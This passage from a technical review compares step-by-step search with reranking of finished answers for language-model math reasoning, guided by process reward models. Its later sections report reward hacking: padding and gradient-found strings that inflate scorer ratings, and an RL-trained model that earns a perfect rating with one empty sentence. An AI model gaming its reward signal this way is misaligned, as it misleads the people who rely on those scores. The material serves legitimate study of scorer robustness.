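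Measuring coverage favors repeated sampling over beam search, because wrong answers don't lower coverage and independent answers are more varied than 32 answers that may descend from a few early steps. Yu and colleagues defend coverage as an upper limit on the accuracy of any final choice among the answers, but they did not report how often a single returned answer would be correct.

Comparing the two methods at the same number of finished answers favors beam search, because it generates eight candidate steps for each one it keeps. Its lead at one answer is over a single unguided attempt, even though it generated about as much text as eight attempts. If both methods generated the same amount of text, beam search's early leads would be smaller and its late deficits larger.

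The PRM's larger deficits may not reflect a weakness of PRMs in general. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on the public Math-Shepherd data, which they report is noisy and lacks labels for some steps, and they suspect this contributed to the PRM's weaker results. The base models also differed between the two arms. For the PRM experiments, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned them on one Math-Shepherd solution per problem, using an incorrect one if the data had no correct solution. They also did not try larger scorers or more training data, which they acknowledge might reduce the flaw.

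### Larger pools and lost paths

In a second set of runs, Yu and colleagues held the beam width at 8 and enlarged only the candidate pool. Coverage on MATH did not improve and sometimes fell. To see why, they studied the first selection of the search, with pools of up to 256 candidates. They counted a candidate as valid if at least one of several rollouts from it (four on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the correct answer. As the pool grew, the share of problems with a valid candidate in the pool rose, but the share with a valid candidate among the scorer's top choices rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Keeping more candidates narrowed the gap between these two shares, but it was still large at a beam width of 16, the widest they tested.

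The proportion of valid candidates at the first selection stays roughly constant as the pool grows. If the scorer's errors followed the same Gaussian distribution for every candidate, the success rate should therefore have risen, as shown earlier. Where it fell, the scorer must have given some wrong steps systematically high ratings or noisier ratings.

Yu and colleagues then traced the failures of full searches that used the value model, with 64 candidates and a beam width of 8. They attributed a failure to generation if no candidate was valid at some step, and to selection if some were valid but the search kept none of them. Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of failures across the six combinations of base model and problem set. It was most often the cause when only a small proportion of candidates were valid.

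Part of that share comes from the definition of a valid candidate. A step counts as valid on MATH if even one of its 16 rollouts succeeds. The value model predicts how likely a partial answer is to end well, so a low score is accurate for a step that rarely succeeds. A search that drops such a step loses a correct path without any error by the scorer. Yu and colleagues did not report how many of the lost paths were of this kind, and they did not repeat the analysis for the PRM, for which they expected similar results.

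### Two ways to rely less on the scorer

Yu and colleagues tried two simple changes to the selection rule. The first replaces strict ranking with weighted random choice, where a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to exp(rating/*T*) and a higher temperature *T* makes the choice more nearly uniform. The second completes each candidate once with the base model, rates the finished answer with the same value model, and selects using a weighted average of that rating and the original one. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, in how often a selection keeps a valid path when one is available. The base model was DeepSeekMath.

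| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, left out | Level 5, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, *T* = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random, *T* = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random, *T* = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Rollout, weight 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Rollout, weight 0.75 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| Rollout rating only | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

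The results at *T* = 10 are surprising. The value model learned from labels of 0 and 1, so its ratings should lie mostly between those numbers. At this temperature, a rating of 1 gets only about 1.1 times the weight of a rating of 0, which is close to picking eight of the 64 candidates at random. Near-random picks therefore kept a valid path more often than the scorer's top eight did, on all four problem sets. The measure helps to explain this. A selection succeeds if any valid path survives, so eight scattered picks have an advantage over eight similar ones. (The search already avoided exact duplicates where it could, but not rewordings of the same step.)

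Rollouts helped less, and they worked best when selection ignored the partial answer's rating. The scorer seems more accurate on finished answers than on unfinished ones. Rollouts take a lot of compute, though. Completing each of 64 first steps produces 64 independent answers, twice the largest sample size in the main comparison, before the search takes its second step.

Yu and colleagues applied both changes to individual selections and did not report coverage or accuracy for whole searches that used them. A near-random beam would also keep many bad paths and lose guidance at every step. The gains are a reason to try looser selection, but they don't show that it solves more problems.

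### When rare tokens crowd out the best answer

Beam search can lose the best path even when no learned scorer guides the search. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyse a version that works token by token and prunes by the base model's likelihood. It uses a reward model only at the end, to choose among the finished answers in the last beam. The theory therefore doesn't cover searches that prune with a PRM or value model.

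He et al. assume that the search can sample from the base model but can't read its probabilities. At each step, it draws *N* next tokens for every text in the beam and estimates each token's probability as its share of the draws. It multiplies the estimates along each path and keeps the paths with the highest products. They construct a case in which the base model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/*C*. If *N* is at most *C*²/16, the search loses the best answer at least half the time, for any beam width from 2 to *N*/2.

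Suppose the correct first and second tokens each have a probability of 2%, the other 98% is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and *N* = 100. The correct first token appears about twice in 100 draws, so its estimated probability is about 0.02. Nearly all the other draws are different wrong tokens that appear once each, so each gets an estimate of 0.01, about a thousand times its true probability. In the constructed case, a wrong first token has only two continuations, each with a probability of one half. A wrong two-token path therefore scores about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, while the correct one scores about 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. There are enough wrong paths to fill the beam, even though the correct path's true probability is about 80 times that of any one of them.

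The theorem requires *C* to be at least 50 and far below the fourth root of the vocabulary size, which implies a vocabulary much larger than 6 million tokens. Real models have tens or hundreds of thousands. The proof uses this condition to ensure that wrong tokens rarely repeat, but in the example the chance of any repeat is already under 5%, so the mechanism doesn't need an enormous vocabulary. It works only when probabilities are estimated by counting. A developer who runs an open model can read the exact probabilities, and the rare tokens then lose their advantage.

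He and colleagues' remedy, confidence-filtered beam search, discards any token whose share of the draws falls below a threshold before it ranks the paths. The theory sets the threshold slightly below the correct token's true probability, at (1 − 1/*L*)/*C* for an answer of *L* tokens. With *L* = 10 in the example, the threshold is 0.018, so every token drawn only once disappears. The correct token can also fail the test: with 100 draws, it appears fewer than twice about 40% of the time. The filter therefore needs more draws to be safe, and He and colleagues prove that a number proportional to

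C × max{ L² log(2L/δ), (1/κ²)(log(eC) + [log(1/bδ)]₊) }

is enough to hold the chance of losing the best answer to δ. Here *b* is the beam width, κ measures how far the best path leads its rivals in likelihood, and [ ]₊ replaces a negative number with zero. For fixed *L*, κ and δ, the requirement grows almost in proportion to *C*, where unfiltered search can need a number that grows with *C*².

The growth rates are less informative about practical sizes. For *L* = 10 and δ = 0.1, the proof requires at least 1,060 × *C* draws at each step, or about 53,000 when *C* = 50. For these values, the quadratic lower bound for unfiltered search is only 156. It exceeds the filtered search's requirement when *C* is above about 17,000, where the correct token has a probability below 0.006%. Filtering may well help at much smaller sizes, since the proof's constants are probably loose, but the bounds alone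 don't show that it does.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes prefix competitiveness, meaning that at every length, the opening of the best answer is more likely under the base model than any other opening of that length, by an average factor of at least *e*^κ per token. He and colleagues show that a condition of this kind is necessary. If the correct token has a probability of 1/8 and a wrong one has 7/8, a beam of width 1 discards the correct token at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

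The assumption is very strong. When two openings differ only in their last token, and one of them begins the best answer, the assumption implies that the correct token is the most likely next token. This holds at every step, so with access to the base model's probabilities, always choosing the most likely token would find the best answer without a beam or a reward model. He and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds if a few rival openings, fewer than the beam width, break the rule at each length. Under this weaker assumption, a beam can still help. Dalal and colleagues' results with perplexity, described earlier, give reason to doubt that likelihood and correctness correspond so closely in practice.

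The theoretical threshold also depends on the probability of the correct token, which is unknown in advance. In practice, He and colleagues set the threshold to a fraction γ of the most frequent token's share, usually with γ = 0.3.

The near-linear bound covers only the risk of losing the best answer during the search. The full guarantee adds an error term for the reward model's final choice, 2√(*C̄*ε²), where ε² is the reward model's average squared error and *C̄* is the product of the values of *C* along the whole answer. *C̄* can grow exponentially with the answer's length, and more sampling does not reduce the error term. In He and colleagues' hardest simulation, *C̄* is 100 and ε² is 0.01, so the term equals 2. Since the largest possible loss is 1, the guarantee gives no useful limit in that case.

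### The experiments with filtering

Most of the tests used a simulated language model with 100 possible tokens. He and colleagues defined the correct answer as the model's most probable one, so the simulation builds in the theory's assumption that likelihood and correctness are aligned. Filtering helped most when a single sample had a 1% chance of being correct. At 30%, most methods performed about equally well. When they lengthened the answers to as many as 40 tokens, best-of-*n* and majority voting lost accuracy quickly, while both kinds of beam search stayed more accurate and the filtered kind did best.

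They also tested a real model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 500 multiplications of 4 × 4 integer matrices. With 12 draws per step and a beam width of 2, filtered search got 38.8% right, unfiltered search 37.2%, best-of-*n* 33.2% and majority voting 30.4%, at roughly similar sampling budgets. The two beam searches differ by eight problems, well within sampling error. Filtered search's lead over best-of-*n* is larger but still less than two standard errors if the two measurements are independent.

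The next table shows accuracy in percent for other beam widths and thresholds, still with 12 draws per step.

| Beam width | No filter | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 38.8 | 31.8 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 37.4 | 30.2 |
| 8 | 53.6 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 36.4 | 30.0 |

The usual setting, γ = 0.3, was best at beam width 2 but worse than no filter at widths 4 and 8. A milder filter gained 3.0 points at width 4 and 1.4 at width 8, but He and colleagues chose that setting using the same 500 problems on which they measured these gains. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more common and so gives a filter more to remove. Widening the beam from 2 to 8 without a filter added 16.4 points, far more than any threshold did, though it needed a larger sampling budget.

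## Step-by-step search compared with reranking finished answers

Best-of-*n* and step-level beam search belong to the same family of methods. Joo and Klabjan fix the number of candidates at each step and vary how many the search keeps. Keeping every candidate gives best-of-*n*, because the search prunes nothing until the end. Keeping only one gives greedy search, in which the base model writes several possible next steps, the search adds the highest-rated one to the answer, and the cycle repeats.

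Greedy search can give a scorer far more influence over the text than reranking finished answers can. Whatever the scorer prefers, best-of-8 can make any particular answer at most eight times as likely as in a single sample from the base model. Greedy search with six candidates per step can make each step up to six times as likely, and over nine steps these factors multiply to 6⁹, about 10 million. Actual increases are usually much smaller, because reaching the limit requires the scorer to prefer steps that the base model almost never writes. Search can therefore reach both good and bad answers that eight samples would miss.

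### No gain on 23 benchmarks

Cinquin and colleagues measured how much this extra reliance on the scorer helps or hurts. Their base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model specialised in mathematics. Their scorer was a PRM of the same size from the same developer, trained on GSM8K and MATH problems. They used 23 benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions, and the averages below weight them equally.

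| Method | Ratings it uses | Accuracy (%) | Tokens written (best-of-8 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 8 answers correct | none | 79.8 | 1 |
| Majority vote among 8 | none | 71.4 | 1 |
| Best-of-8, last-step rating | finished answers | 72.7 | 1 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | every step | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | every step | 71.2 | 2.3 |
| Beam search, width 4 | every step | 71.9 | 2.6 |
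| MCTS | finished rollouts | 71.2 | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | every step | 46.0 | 8.0 |

No search method beat best-of-8 on average, and most of them generated much more text. Best-of-*n* could have drawn about 20 samples with the tokens beam search used, and about 87 with the tokens MCTS used. The exception is greedy search with six candidates, which generated a third less text than best-of-8 and scored 1.1 points lower. A fair comparison would be with best-of-5 or best-of-6, but Cinquin and colleagues ran best-of-*n* only at *n* = 8.

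In a benchmark-by-benchmark comparison using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, beam search and MCTS did not differ significantly from best-of-8. Both versions of greedy search were significantly worse, with p-values of about 0.04, but roughly one of the 15 comparisons would fall below 0.05 by chance. The result is best read as step-by-step search matching best-of-8 on accuracy while using more compute.

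Best-of-8's lead over MCTS comes from a single benchmark. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, MCTS scored 31.7%, while best-of-8, greedy search and beam search all scored between 72% and 74%. Without that benchmark, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. A 40-point gap looks more like a fault in the run than a weakness of the method. MCTS also may not have run on all the same problems as the other methods in one set of Chinese examination questions, because its score of 79.4% does not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 91, while every other method's score does.

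Greedy best-first search did badly because it often failed to reach a final answer. It always extends the highest-rated partial answer anywhere in the tree, so it can keep returning to short, well-rated openings until the budget runs out. It finished only 53% of the time, compared with about 98% for best-of-8. A variant meant to favour deeper steps finished 57% of the time and scored 48.1%.

Search did sometimes solve problems that independent sampling missed. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American competition, at least one of the eight sampled answers was correct for seven of the 30 problems, and MCTS solved eight. Beam search solved nine when it ranked paths by their accumulated ratings but five when it ranked them by the latest rating alone, so the gains of one or two problems over sampling may be luck.

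### Ratings near the end and further back

Cinquin and colleagues attribute the lack of gain to the PRM's ratings of unfinished answers. They found that the correlation between a step's rating and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 for steps near the end and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

If half the answers are correct, and ratings of correct and incorrect answers are Gaussian with the same spread, a correlation of 0.5 means the scorer rates a correct answer above an incorrect one 79% of the time. At 0.37, it does so 71% of the time. In Dalal and colleagues' formula, *D*/*s* falls from about 1.2 to 0.8.

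Some of the decline in correlation at early steps would occur even with a perfect scorer. In the pencil problem, 3 × 12 = 36 is a sound first step, but the base model may still get the subtraction wrong, and a rating of the first step can't predict that error. The answers also differ in length, averaging 9.7 steps, so a step ten places from the end must come from a longer-than-average answer, probably to a harder problem.

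The correlations may also overstate how useful the ratings are for selection. Cinquin and colleagues calculated them over answers to many different problems, so a scorer's correlation can rise because it gives higher ratings to answers to easy problems. This doesn't help with selection, which compares answers to the same problem. The results for different ways of combining step ratings fit this explanation. An answer's lowest step rating had the highest correlation with correctness on 14 of the 23 benchmarks, and the last step's rating did on only two, yet selecting by the last step's rating was no less accurate.

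Cinquin and colleagues also report that the PRM generalises poorly out of distribution. The correlation for the last step's rating averages 0.63 over GSM8K and MATH, the two sources of its training problems, and 0.47 over the other 21 benchmarks. The gap persists for earlier steps, back to about 30 before the end, where both correlations are low. But six of the 21 have a higher correlation than GSM8K's 0.56, and some of those, including SVAMP, another set of elementary word problems, closely resemble the training problems.

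Search was not clearly at a greater disadvantage where the ratings were weaker. Beam search trailed best-of-8 by 0.9 points on the unfamiliar benchmarks and 0.6 on the familiar ones. Yu and colleagues found a larger deficit for a value model out of distribution, but with a larger budget of 32 finished answers.

### What a PRM can be trusted for

The best search method depends on which ratings are reliable, and Cinquin and colleagues distinguish three scenarios.

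- If the PRM ranks all possible next steps correctly, greedy search is the best method, and sampling more candidates per step should help.
- If only the ratings of finished answers are reliable, the search should look for the highest-rated finished answer, as best-of-*n* and their version of MCTS do.
- If the ratings of unfinished answers are useful but noisy, they are worth following to some extent, but it is unclear what the search should maximise.

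To test the most optimistic scenario, they devised a stopping rule for greedy search. After sampling some candidates for a step, the software fits a probability distribution to their ratings and estimates how much one more candidate would raise the highest rating. It samples again if the expected gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise commits to the best candidate. The rule adapts the solution to a classic economics problem in which a searcher pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and must decide when to stop. A constant threshold gave 70.5% accuracy. A threshold that rose as the budget ran down, which allows more exploration in the early steps, gave 71.4%. Both were significantly below best-of-8.

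The rule treats a high rating as the goal, so if the rating is partly error, the rule uses tokens to find larger errors as well as better steps. The two runs of plain greedy search are consistent with this, since going from 6 to 20 candidates per step more than tripled the tokens while accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%. The drop was small, however, which suggests that the extra selection did little harm at this scale.

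Cinquin and colleagues conclude that their PRM lies between the two less optimistic scenarios. They note that MCTS, which used only ratings of finished answers, had the best average rank among the search methods. They also note that beam search can tolerate a poorly rated step because it keeps several paths. The accuracy figures give this only limited support, since beam search and greedy search with six candidates did not differ significantly.

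They also cite the gap between coverage and accuracy as evidence that the PRM misjudges how promising a step is. But best-of-8 selected answers by the last step's rating, so the gap comes from errors in those ratings, which they consider the most reliable. Such errors are a problem for any method that uses the PRM.

The study covers one base model with one PRM at small budgets. Cinquin and colleagues expect other PRMs with the same weaknesses to give similar results, but it is not known how many have them. Apart from the two greedy runs, they did not increase the budget within each search method, so their results show no gain from search but do not show a decline as the budget grows. They also did not report whether search returned higher-rated answers than best-of-8, so we cannot tell whether search found answers whose high ratings were wrong or failed to find highly rated answers.

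### Studies in which search wins

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, compared the same kinds of method and got a different ranking. They built their PRMs from Qwen2.5 models, using language models to label steps from rollouts and keeping a label only if several models agreed on where the error was. On two sets of mathematics problems, MCTS was the most accurate method as the generation budget grew, followed by beam search, best-of-*n* and majority voting.

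Under a time limit, best-of-*n* was ahead at first. MCTS overtook it when given more hours, and beam search needed longer to become competitive. This is plausible because best-of-*n* can write all its answers in parallel, while a search has to wait for ratings between steps, a delay that a comparison by tokens doesn't measure.

Chen and colleagues published the study at the AAAI conference in 2026. They plot the accuracies of the search methods but do not give the numbers in the text, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. The conditions also favoured search, because both test sets resemble the PRM's training problems, and one, PRM800K, is also a source of its training data. Any overlap between the test and training problems would make the PRM look more accurate than it would be on new problems.

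The same study offers some evidence that a PRM can be useful outside its training domain. PRMs trained on mathematics reranked eight programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, accuracy rose from 14.2% for a single program to 22.6%, compared with 18.7% using a PRM trained on code. With a stronger base model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and four programs, reranking did not help on another benchmark, BigCodeBench (54.2% against 54.3%). The PRMs rated finished programs in these tests, so the results do not show that ratings of unfinished work transfer equally well.

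Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier success for search in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, an attempt to reproduce the abilities of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model, as both base model and scorer. Their search, a variant of MCTS, compares all the endpoints of the current tree and extends those rated well above the average. They tested it on 500 problems from each of four benchmarks.

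| Benchmark | Single answer (%) | Best-of-100 (%) | Tree search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 58.3 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM-Hard | 38.5 | 38.8 | 41.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.2 | 30.3 | 34.3 |
| College Math | 39.0 | 43.0 | 44.8 |

Search was ahead on all four, by 2.5 points on average. That is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, and a problem-by-problem comparison might be more precise. The baseline was also much stronger than best-of-8.

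But the search used several aids that best-of-100 lacked. It rated a step by completing it several times and averaging the scorer's ratings of the finished answers, with added credit for answers that appeared often, a form of majority voting. It also used a calculator to check the arithmetic. The calculator may explain the gain on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, where choosing among 100 answers added only 0.3 points. Jiang and colleagues report no search without the calculator and no best-of-100 with it, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using the scorer during search.

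*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) tested how accurate a scorer must be for tree search to help, using a simulated scorer set to different levels of accuracy. On tasks that included turning questions into database queries, tree search did worse than both reranking and repeated correction of a finished answer when the scorer's accuracy was 80% or less.

Tree search sometimes failed even with a scorer that judged finished answers without error. In 12 of 25 examined problems that repeated correction solved and tree search did not, tree search chose a wrong partial program from among several with the same rating. This scorer rates every step zero until the search has found a correct program, so it cannot guide the first few selections.

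### Where the results conflict

The studies differ in scorer, budget and baseline.

| Study | Scorer | Budget | Search against best-of-*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinquin and colleagues | 7B PRM, mostly on unfamiliar benchmarks | best-of-8 against searches with 0.7 to 11 times the tokens | no gain |
| Chen and colleagues | PRM with filtered labels, on familiar kinds of problem | equal budgets over a range | MCTS and beam search ahead |
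| Jiang and colleagues | 8B whole-answer model, applied to rollouts | best-of-100 against search with voting and a calculator | 1.8 to 4.0 points ahead |

The MCTS results disagree less than the averages suggest. On the familiar benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, Cinquin and colleagues' MCTS scored 89.1% and 96.7%, slightly above best-of-8's 88.2% and 96.4%. Chen and colleagues also found MCTS ahead on similar problems, but at equal budgets, whereas Cinquin and colleagues' MCTS needed 11 times as much text for its small lead. More samples might have closed that gap, but they do not reliably help best-of-*n* either. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on MATH, raising *n* from 5 to 40 improved best-of-*n* from 65.2% to 66.6% with one version of their scorer, but lowered it from 65.6% to 63.8% with a less specialised version.

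The conflicting results on beam search are harder to explain. On MATH, Cinquin and colleagues' beam search scored 86.8%, 1.4 points below best-of-8, despite generating more text, whereas Chen and colleagues found beam search ahead at equal budgets. A more accurate scorer or a different base model could account for this, but neither study varied one while holding the other fixed. Beam search can also lose an early lead as the budget grows, as it did for Snell and colleagues, so results from a single setting, like Cinquin and colleagues', cannot settle which method is better.

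Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that it matters a great deal whether the scorer rates rollouts or unfinished answers. In a separate test on MATH, they used it to rate unfinished answers. Greedy search with 20 candidates per step reached 61.8%, and beam search with 20 candidates and five surviving paths reached 62.4%. Best-of-20 reached 66.4%, apparently with the same versions of the models, although beam search generated at least as much text as best-of-20. This was a hard test for the scorer, which had been trained only on complete answers. The search that beat best-of-100 used finished rollouts instead, as did the best of Yu and colleagues' rollout rules. Even with rollouts, beam search was the weakest of Jiang and colleagues' three searches, which they attribute to its inability to backtrack.

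## Which scoring errors a search can exploit, and training against them

The harm a search can do depends on which wrong texts the scorer rates highly and on whether the search can find them. Snell and colleagues published several beam-search samples with a rating for every step. One problem gives exchange rates between invented units and asks how many "daps" equal 42 "baps". The base model reaches the right answer, 40, while the rating climbs from 0.21 to 0.92. It then writes repeatedly that it is done and that this is its final answer, and the scorer gives about 0.9 to most of these remarks and to a blank step. In another sample, the base model finds that *x* = 1600 and keeps restating it, at ratings between 0.91 and 0.95.

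Both answers are correct, so the filler in these samples only adds tokens. The ratings may not be errors, because this scorer predicts whether the finished answer will be correct, and a harmless remark after a correct result doesn't change that. But ranking steps by this rating doesn't favor finishing over adding another harmless remark. Each search ran for at most 40 rounds, so a search that used them up on remarks before reaching a result would fail.

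The other symptom, solutions only one or two steps long, seems more likely to reduce accuracy because such solutions leave out most of the working. Snell and colleagues think easy problems suffer most because the scorer is mostly right about them, so further optimization mainly amplifies irrelevant features that affect its ratings. Another, simpler reason may be that when most candidates are already correct, a search can raise accuracy only slightly but could lower it a lot.

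### Ratings of edited solutions

Editing solutions and rating them again shows more directly what a PRM responds to. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with two open PRMs of 7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench, a collection in which people have marked the errors. Four kinds leave the reasoning intact and four should make it invalid. The table gives the average change in rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

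| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style barely moved the ratings, so neither PRM shows much of the bias towards long answers that researchers have found in whole-answer reward models. Corrupted logic gave inconsistent results. The ratings from Qwen's PRM changed sharply when numbers were altered but hardly at all when the question was missing. For an unfounded assumption, they fell by 0.78 on average, but while many fell by the full 1, a substantial share barely changed. A search would favour the wrong solutions whose ratings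 barely changed.

Two of these results need caution. According to the paper's text, Skywork's PRM reacts strongly to the swapped question and Qwen's hardly reacts, but the averages show the opposite. Also, an added assumption doesn't always affect the answer. In Tiwari and colleagues' example, the new text assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues the calculation. If no later step uses the assumption, ignoring it doesn't make the PRM wrong about the answer.

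Work on length and format has mostly looked at how developers combine step ratings into a single rating. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues for the claim that adding up step ratings can reward long or repetitive answers, while using the lowest rating can discourage them. It also cites Shihab and Afrin's earlier test, EST-PRM, which inflated steps, reordered them and added expressions of confidence without changing whether the solution was right, then measured how much the ratings rose. A step's position matters too, since Cinquin and colleagues found that ratings of early steps are less informative about the final answer.

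### Padding that hides a mistake

Shihab and Afrin's main finding is about averages. Suppose a wrong solution to the pencil problem has two steps, 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 7 = 31, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.3. Its average is 0.6, well below the 0.8 of a correct solution whose steps get 0.9 and 0.7. Now add four remarks that claim to check the result, each with a rating of 0.95. The wrong solution's average rises to 0.83, and it wins. In general, adding *m* steps with average rating *u* to *k* steps with average rating *r* changes the average by

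(m / (k + m)) × (u − r)

The lowest rating is still 0.3, because adding steps can never raise the minimum. A rule that uses only the last step's rating, as Snell and colleagues' did, is safe only if that rating still reflects the earlier mistake.

Shihab and Afrin used quality-diversity search to look for such cases. The method sorts attacks into a grid, here five kinds of edit at five strengths, and keeps the most successful attack in each cell, so it finds different weaknesses instead of many versions of one. They made 45 attempts on each of 107 correct GSM8K solutions, and counted an attack only if it turned the correct answer into a wrong one and raised the overall rating.

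When a solution's score was the average of the step ratings from Qwen's PRM, 44 attacks succeeded, and the largest gain was 0.294. When the score was the lowest step rating, only one attack succeeded. Padding was probably the cause, since all 47 successes in a control run with simpler edits came from the two kinds of edit that add text. About 17% of the problems had at least one successful attack, but under 4% had one that raised the score by more than 0.1.

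On the harder MATH problems, 19 attacks still succeeded when the minimum was used, but none raised the rating by more than 0.02, compared with 0.232 under the average. Hundreds of attacks succeeded under both rules against another PRM, from the RLHFlow project, but the largest gain was 0.005. A gain that small would matter only when two candidates are almost tied.

### Training a model against the scorer

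Tiwari and colleagues also put the PRMs under much stronger pressure by using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the rating, to find short strings of tokens that raise the ratings of flawed solutions. A 100-token string raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average rating of eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and its average rating of eight solutions to other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38 on the second set, and the average from Qwen's PRM did not rise. With eight solutions per set, this comparison shows large differences between PRMs but gives little evidence about small ones.

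They then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM's rating as the only reward. Against the small Skywork PRM, the rating rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Against Qwen's PRM, the rating reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%, because the model learned to write only a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. This PRM was trained to detect errors, and that sentence contains none. The paper's summary figures, ratings above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combine the two runs.

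Accuracy was near zero from the start because these problems are very hard for a model of that size, so training had few correct answers to reinforce. The Skywork run therefore shows a rating rising without any gain in quality, but not how much quality a more capable model would lose in training.

To find out what the model had learned in the Skywork run, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average rating had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and it fell to 0.472 after rewording. Style therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% survived rewording but can't be credited to better reasoning, because accuracy hardly improved.

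Rewording lowered ratings by about 0.02 in the earlier test and 0.17 here. The two tests used Skywork PRMs of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap. Training may also have pushed the text towards phrasings that are rare in ordinary solutions, in which case a test on ordinary text would miss the weakness.

These experiments show which errors the PRMs contain, but they don't show that a search of ordinary size would find them. Best-of-*n* can raise an answer's probability at most *n*-fold, so no realistic budget would let it find a particular string of 100 improbable tokens. Training is also stronger than a search on one problem, because each update changes the model that writes the next answers. The content-free opening sentence is a more practical worry because base models often write sentences like it. A beam search guided by an error-finding PRM would need few samples to come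 across one and could then keep it. Snell and colleagues' filler steps look similar.

### What a catalogue of attacks can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin prove that finding and repairing weaknesses in 90% of a grid doesn't guarantee that the worst remaining weakness shrinks by about 90%, since the worst weakness may be in a cell that nobody repaired. Suppose repairs limit the gain from any attack to 0.02 in 90% of the cells, but attacks in the other cells can still gain up to 0.3. The largest possible gain, averaged over cells, is then at most 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048, but the worst case is still 0.3.

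One illustration used an artificial grid of 576 cells with known weaknesses. After 96% of the cells were repaired, the worst remaining weakness was still 62% as large as the original maximum. After 99.8% were repaired, it was 15% as large.

Bounding the worst case requires a measure of distance between attacks. Suppose every possible attack lies within a distance *d* of one that the developers have checked, the gain changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and no checked attack gains more than ε. Then no attack can gain more than ε + *Ld*. Shihab and Afrin's estimates for Qwen's PRM give a bound of 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, which is more than the largest gain they observed. The bound fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25 cells as checked.

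They rightly call these numbers diagnostics rather than certificates, because two attacks in the same cell can differ greatly, a finite search may miss the strongest attack in a cell, and the grid covers only edits that its designers thought of. The catalogue also didn't need a special search method. At the same budget, random edits and systematic enumeration filled 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for the special method.

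The attacks also came from templates, not from a base model trying to solve the problem, so the tests don't measure how often a base model would write a padded wrong answer. They do show that Qwen's PRM can score such an answer higher than a correct one, and best-of-*n* picks the answer with the highest score.

### Retraining to accept fewer wrong steps

A developer can also try to correct the scorer itself. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces many of the errors to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, a public set of solutions with human labels for each step, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution incorrect even if many of its other steps are correct. A PRM that learns to label each step separately from this data tends to accept too many steps.

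Their theorem describes the cost for best-of-*n*. Suppose that the scorer only accepts or rejects answers, that a share *p* of the answers is correct, and that the scorer accepts every correct answer and a fraction α of the wrong ones. As *n* grows, the chance that the selected answer is correct approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

This is Iyengar's limit, described earlier, for a scorer with only two ratings. Agrawal and colleagues say that rejecting correct answers, by contrast, only slows progress towards 100%. That holds only if the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts a fraction α of wrong answers and rejects a fraction β of correct ones, the limit is *p*(1 − β) / (*p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α), so both kinds of error lower it. With half the answers correct and α = 0.2, raising β from 0 to 0.5 lowers the limit from 83% to 71%.

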